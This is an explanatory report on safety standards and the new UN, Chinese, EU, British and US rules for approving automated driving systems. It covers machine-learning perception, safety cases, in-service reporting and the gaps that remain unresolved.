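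The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard on machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It was still a draft in late 2025. Unless SAE or EUROCAE confirms a final edition, an applicant should treat the text as a proposal and agree on its use with the authority in advance.

Engineers can work around the missing standard by using ASTM F3269, which allows runtime assurance for a function they cannot fully verify. But a monitor that itself needs learned perception would have the same verification problem.

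### Standards for any industry

IEC 61508 bases the required redundancy on the share of failures that are safe or detected. For complex electronics at SIL 3, a single channel is normally acceptable only if that share is at least 99%. If it is between 90% and 99%, the design needs a second channel. This share does not count confident wrong outputs from a neural network that is running without a fault.

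At SIL 2 and above, one table in the standard's software part advises against using "artificial intelligence" to correct faults during operation. People sometimes read this entry as a ban on all learned components, but the standard neither bans learned detectors nor provides a method for them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, they are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. A developer who places a pedestrian detector in Class II should be able to list the additional methods, and an assessor can check each one. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a product cannot comply with it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add some.

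### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Their technical content is largely the same, but their legal effect differs.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. When an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle, the other members that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start the process of adopting all or part of the text into its own law. A member that finds it cannot do so gives the reason in writing.

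The working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, use both numbers. The site's *ADS* (2026) records twelve members voting for the GTR, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, the date also given in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported an expected entry into force within about a month of the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

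### What a manufacturer has to show

In March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer has four main duties:

- Safety management system: the company needs audited processes for managing risk over the vehicle's whole life, including a safety policy, clear responsibilities and trained staff.
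- Safety case: it has to present claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.
- Credible tests: it has to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that each test environment is good enough for its purpose.
- In-service reporting: it has to monitor the vehicles after release, report certain events and fit a data recorder.

The wording matters because several requirements are very broad. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group, quotes the January 2026 draft in detail. Negotiators amended parts of it in May and June, so an applicant has to check every quoted phrase against the final version.

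The draft's general requirement is that the system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance objects that nobody has defined this driver in measurable terms. Guidance proposed in July, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, keeps the comparison but leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use crash statistics for a selected group of drivers or a model of good driving behaviour, with no preference between the two.

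The choice of baseline can decide whether a system passes. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, including crashes by drunk and tired drivers. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that careful drivers have half that rate, or 0.105, and another assumes a fifth, or 0.042. A system with a crash rate proven to be no higher than 0.06 would pass under the first assumption and fail under the second. An assessor should therefore examine the baseline as closely as the test results.

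Another paragraph of the draft states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance considers this unachievable, since sensors can lose sight of objects and cars need time to stop. It would prefer the draft to limit unreasonable risk throughout. The objection has some merit, because no finite test can show that a learned component will never cause a collision. But the draft bans only causing collisions, not being involved in them, and it states that causes can be hard to determine.

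Under the draft, a vehicle should help limit harm after a collision by "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". A robotaxi that followed this rule would not have dragged the pedestrian in the Cruise accident. The Alliance points out that help may take a long time to arrive in some places, so the safety case would have to deal separately with places where staying put is dangerous.

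The draft is unusually specific about simulation. According to the Alliance, the draft's credibility requirements extend to the qualifications of people who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance considers this too prescriptive and notes that the draft still gives no threshold for sufficient validation. Qualified staff make a misleading simulator less likely, but an assessor also needs a comparison with track data like the one described earlier.

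### Reporting what happens on the road

The reporting duties depend on what counts as a reportable event. The Alliance criticises draft thresholds based on medical attention and towing. Someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy could count as injured, and a light knock that damages a sensor could leave a car undrivable and in need of towing.

Thresholds for injury and damage can also be too narrow, because a car that illegally passes a school bus may harm nobody. The European Commission has therefore studied measurements that could give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises tests on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one random crash and one random normal drive, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

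Such a measurement is useful for tracking a fleet but is weak evidence about any single drive. Suppose one drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, and a threshold flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal drives, which is consistent with that score. Only about one flagged drive in 25,000 would then end in a crash. A rising number of flagged drives would still be a reason to investigate.

### China, Europe, Britain and the United States

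| Place | Main rule | Who judges the vehicle | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard | Government authorities | In force from July 2027 |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | A national approval authority or its technical service | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with a statement of safety principles | The government authorises vehicles | Principles still in draft |
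| United States | General vehicle safety law and voluntary guidance on automated driving | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Guidance under revision |

China's rule is closely related to the GTR but more detailed. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced, two days after the UN vote, that its mandatory standards would add technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and strengthen user training and information to prevent misuse. Detailed requirements make it easier to compare vehicles, but a vehicle can meet all of them and still have a weakness they don't cover.

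The EU regulation already applies to driverless vehicles. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, authorities assess the driving system against technical specifications, and a 2026 amendment added separate specifications for automated valet parking. Unlike the UN rules, the regulation also includes a figure for overall safety, an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. It appears in a note, and manufacturers may consider it but need not adopt it.

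For comparison, the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles corresponds to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Demonstrating the EU figure from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. No manufacturer can do this before its first approval, so it has to rely largely on argument to show that it meets even a numerical criterion.

Under Britain's law, the safety principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million km and robotaxis crash half as often. The robotaxis drive 100 million km a year, of which 40 million km replaces human driving and the rest is new traffic. They would cause 50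 crashes a year and prevent 40. An assessment of the vehicle alone cannot reveal this increase. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Shoosmiths expects international standards to shape Britain's technical requirements, while the Act governs authorisation and enforcement.

US law fits the UN approach least well. The Alliance explains that federal safety standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles. A requirement to maintain a good safety management system is hard to write that way. The Alliance still supported the GTR, but suggested that procedural duties might belong in a different kind of regulation. Traffic rules are another problem because states and cities write them, and the rules often rely on a driver's judgement.

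NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after crashes among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. Such guidance can improve practice sooner than a rule, but companies can legally ignore it.

### Does approval move the uncertainty onto public roads?

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) criticises the EU regulation for leaving the main uncertainties unresolved at approval. The regulation restricts vehicles to an operating domain, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of the mechanisms inside its components, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing and use, making the public subjects in an endless experiment while regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

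The criticism concerns the EU regulation, but the UN rules also depend on scenario tests and in-service monitoring. Regulators give several reasons for this approach. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, describes a decade of failed predictions that automated driving would become widespread. He expects a common framework to replace fragmented national rules, give manufacturers certainty and increase consumers' confidence. Industry representatives at the vote added that safety cases leave room for innovation.

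Those are mainly reasons for having common rules, and they do not answer Eriksson. A better answer is that no available test can remove the uncertainty beforehand. A pass mark for the detector would not establish whether the car is safe, for the reasons given earlier, and measuring the rate of rare crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The rules also cover more than behaviour, since an authority that reviews a safety case can demand evidence about the architecture, the training data and the monitor.

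Some uncertainty is unavoidable, but that does not justify unlimited public exposure to it. Suppose a manufacturer's cars have driven 10 million km without a serious crash. With 95% confidence, their true rate of serious crashes is below 0.3 per million km. If 100 cars each drive 50,000 km in a year, they could cause up to 1.5 serious crashes on average without contradicting the evidence. With 10,000 cars, the figure is 150. An authority can limit this exposure by tying the size of the fleet to the evidence gathered so far and deciding in advance which results would stop the expansion.

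Openness would also make the arrangement fairer, because people who share the road with driverless cars cannot judge the risk if in-service reports stay between the manufacturer and the authority. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) makes a similar complaint about systems that still need a driver. It argues that each manufacturer can learn from its own fleet, but no central European body looks for problems across all of them. Aviation, rail and shipping, by contrast, have EU agencies and open reporting.

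Eriksson is therefore right that approval does not settle the matter. Regulators cannot eliminate the remaining uncertainty, so the stronger demand is that they limit and disclose it. The motoring federation FIA takes a similar position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcoming the UN rules as a beginning, not as final proof that the technology works.

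### Conflicts between the standards

The standards conflict most sharply over known errors. ISO 26262 requires engineers to resolve the errors they identify, whereas ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 allow some to remain if the risk is acceptable. A team that finds its system missed a pedestrian in the test data therefore needs to decide which rule applies. A sensible policy is to treat a bug in the software that prepares the image as a fault under ISO 26262, and an unrecognised person in a correctly prepared image as an insufficiency under the other two standards. A wrong label in the training data is harder to classify, because a person made the mistake but it appears in service as poor performance.

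The same car may also have to meet conflicting safety targets, such as being as safe as a careful driver, posing no unreasonable risk and staying within a company's own limit on deaths per hour. The safety case should state each target separately, because evidence that the car meets one may not show that it meets another.

In some markets, an approval authority can read a confidential safety case and ask for more tests, while in the US the manufacturer certifies compliance without prior approval. A company selling in both kinds of market can use the same technical argument, but it cannot assume that approval in one will count in the other.

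### What the rules leave uncovered

The largest gap in the rules concerns end-to-end systems. Japan has proposed that the UN working group identify the problems, discuss possible requirements and then amend the rules. Its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions that these systems' decisions are hard to understand, their results hard to reproduce and the causes of their accidents hard to find. The group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Until then, developers of end-to-end systems have to meet general requirements with evidence suited to those systems, mostly from closed-loop tests. The two Chinese drafts on end-to-end models may help sooner, but they are voluntary.

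How to approve updates to learned components is also an open question. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, in which authorities would audit how a company handles data, trains models, controls changes and monitors the results. The proposal would avoid product-specific AI tests and fresh approval for each model update. That would save much work, but an audited process can still produce a model that is worse in some situations, as happened when researchers retrained TaxiNet. If regulators adopt the proposal, they should still require a comparison of the old and new models.

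Remote staff receive little attention considering how much influence they have. A British paper distinguishes remote assistance, where staff give information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, where staff take control. It also raises the question of what the vehicle should do when help does not come. After the incident in Austin, regulators should add a requirement for what the vehicle does when the help is wrong.

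According to another British paper, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. A manufacturer could therefore receive approval without anyone checking that it meets a particular requirement. The detailed guidance meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently is also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation can take effect.

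Fallbacks also need clarification. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the system to carry out its own fallback if the person in the driver's seat is not ready to take over in time. They also want control to pass gradually, and the system to be able to increase its control again if the car becomes unsafe. Experts have postponed deciding how to treat cases where the place the car stopped contributes to a later collision.

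Britain is considering whether an authority could approve a supplier's driving system separately, so that a manufacturer could then install it in several types of vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments, but the supplier might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. The system may also perform differently in another vehicle, for example if a detector approved with a camera 1.5 metres above the road is used at 2.5 metres in a van. The approval would therefore have to state the permitted mounting, brakes and vehicle dimensions as assumptions, and someone would have to check them in every new vehicle.
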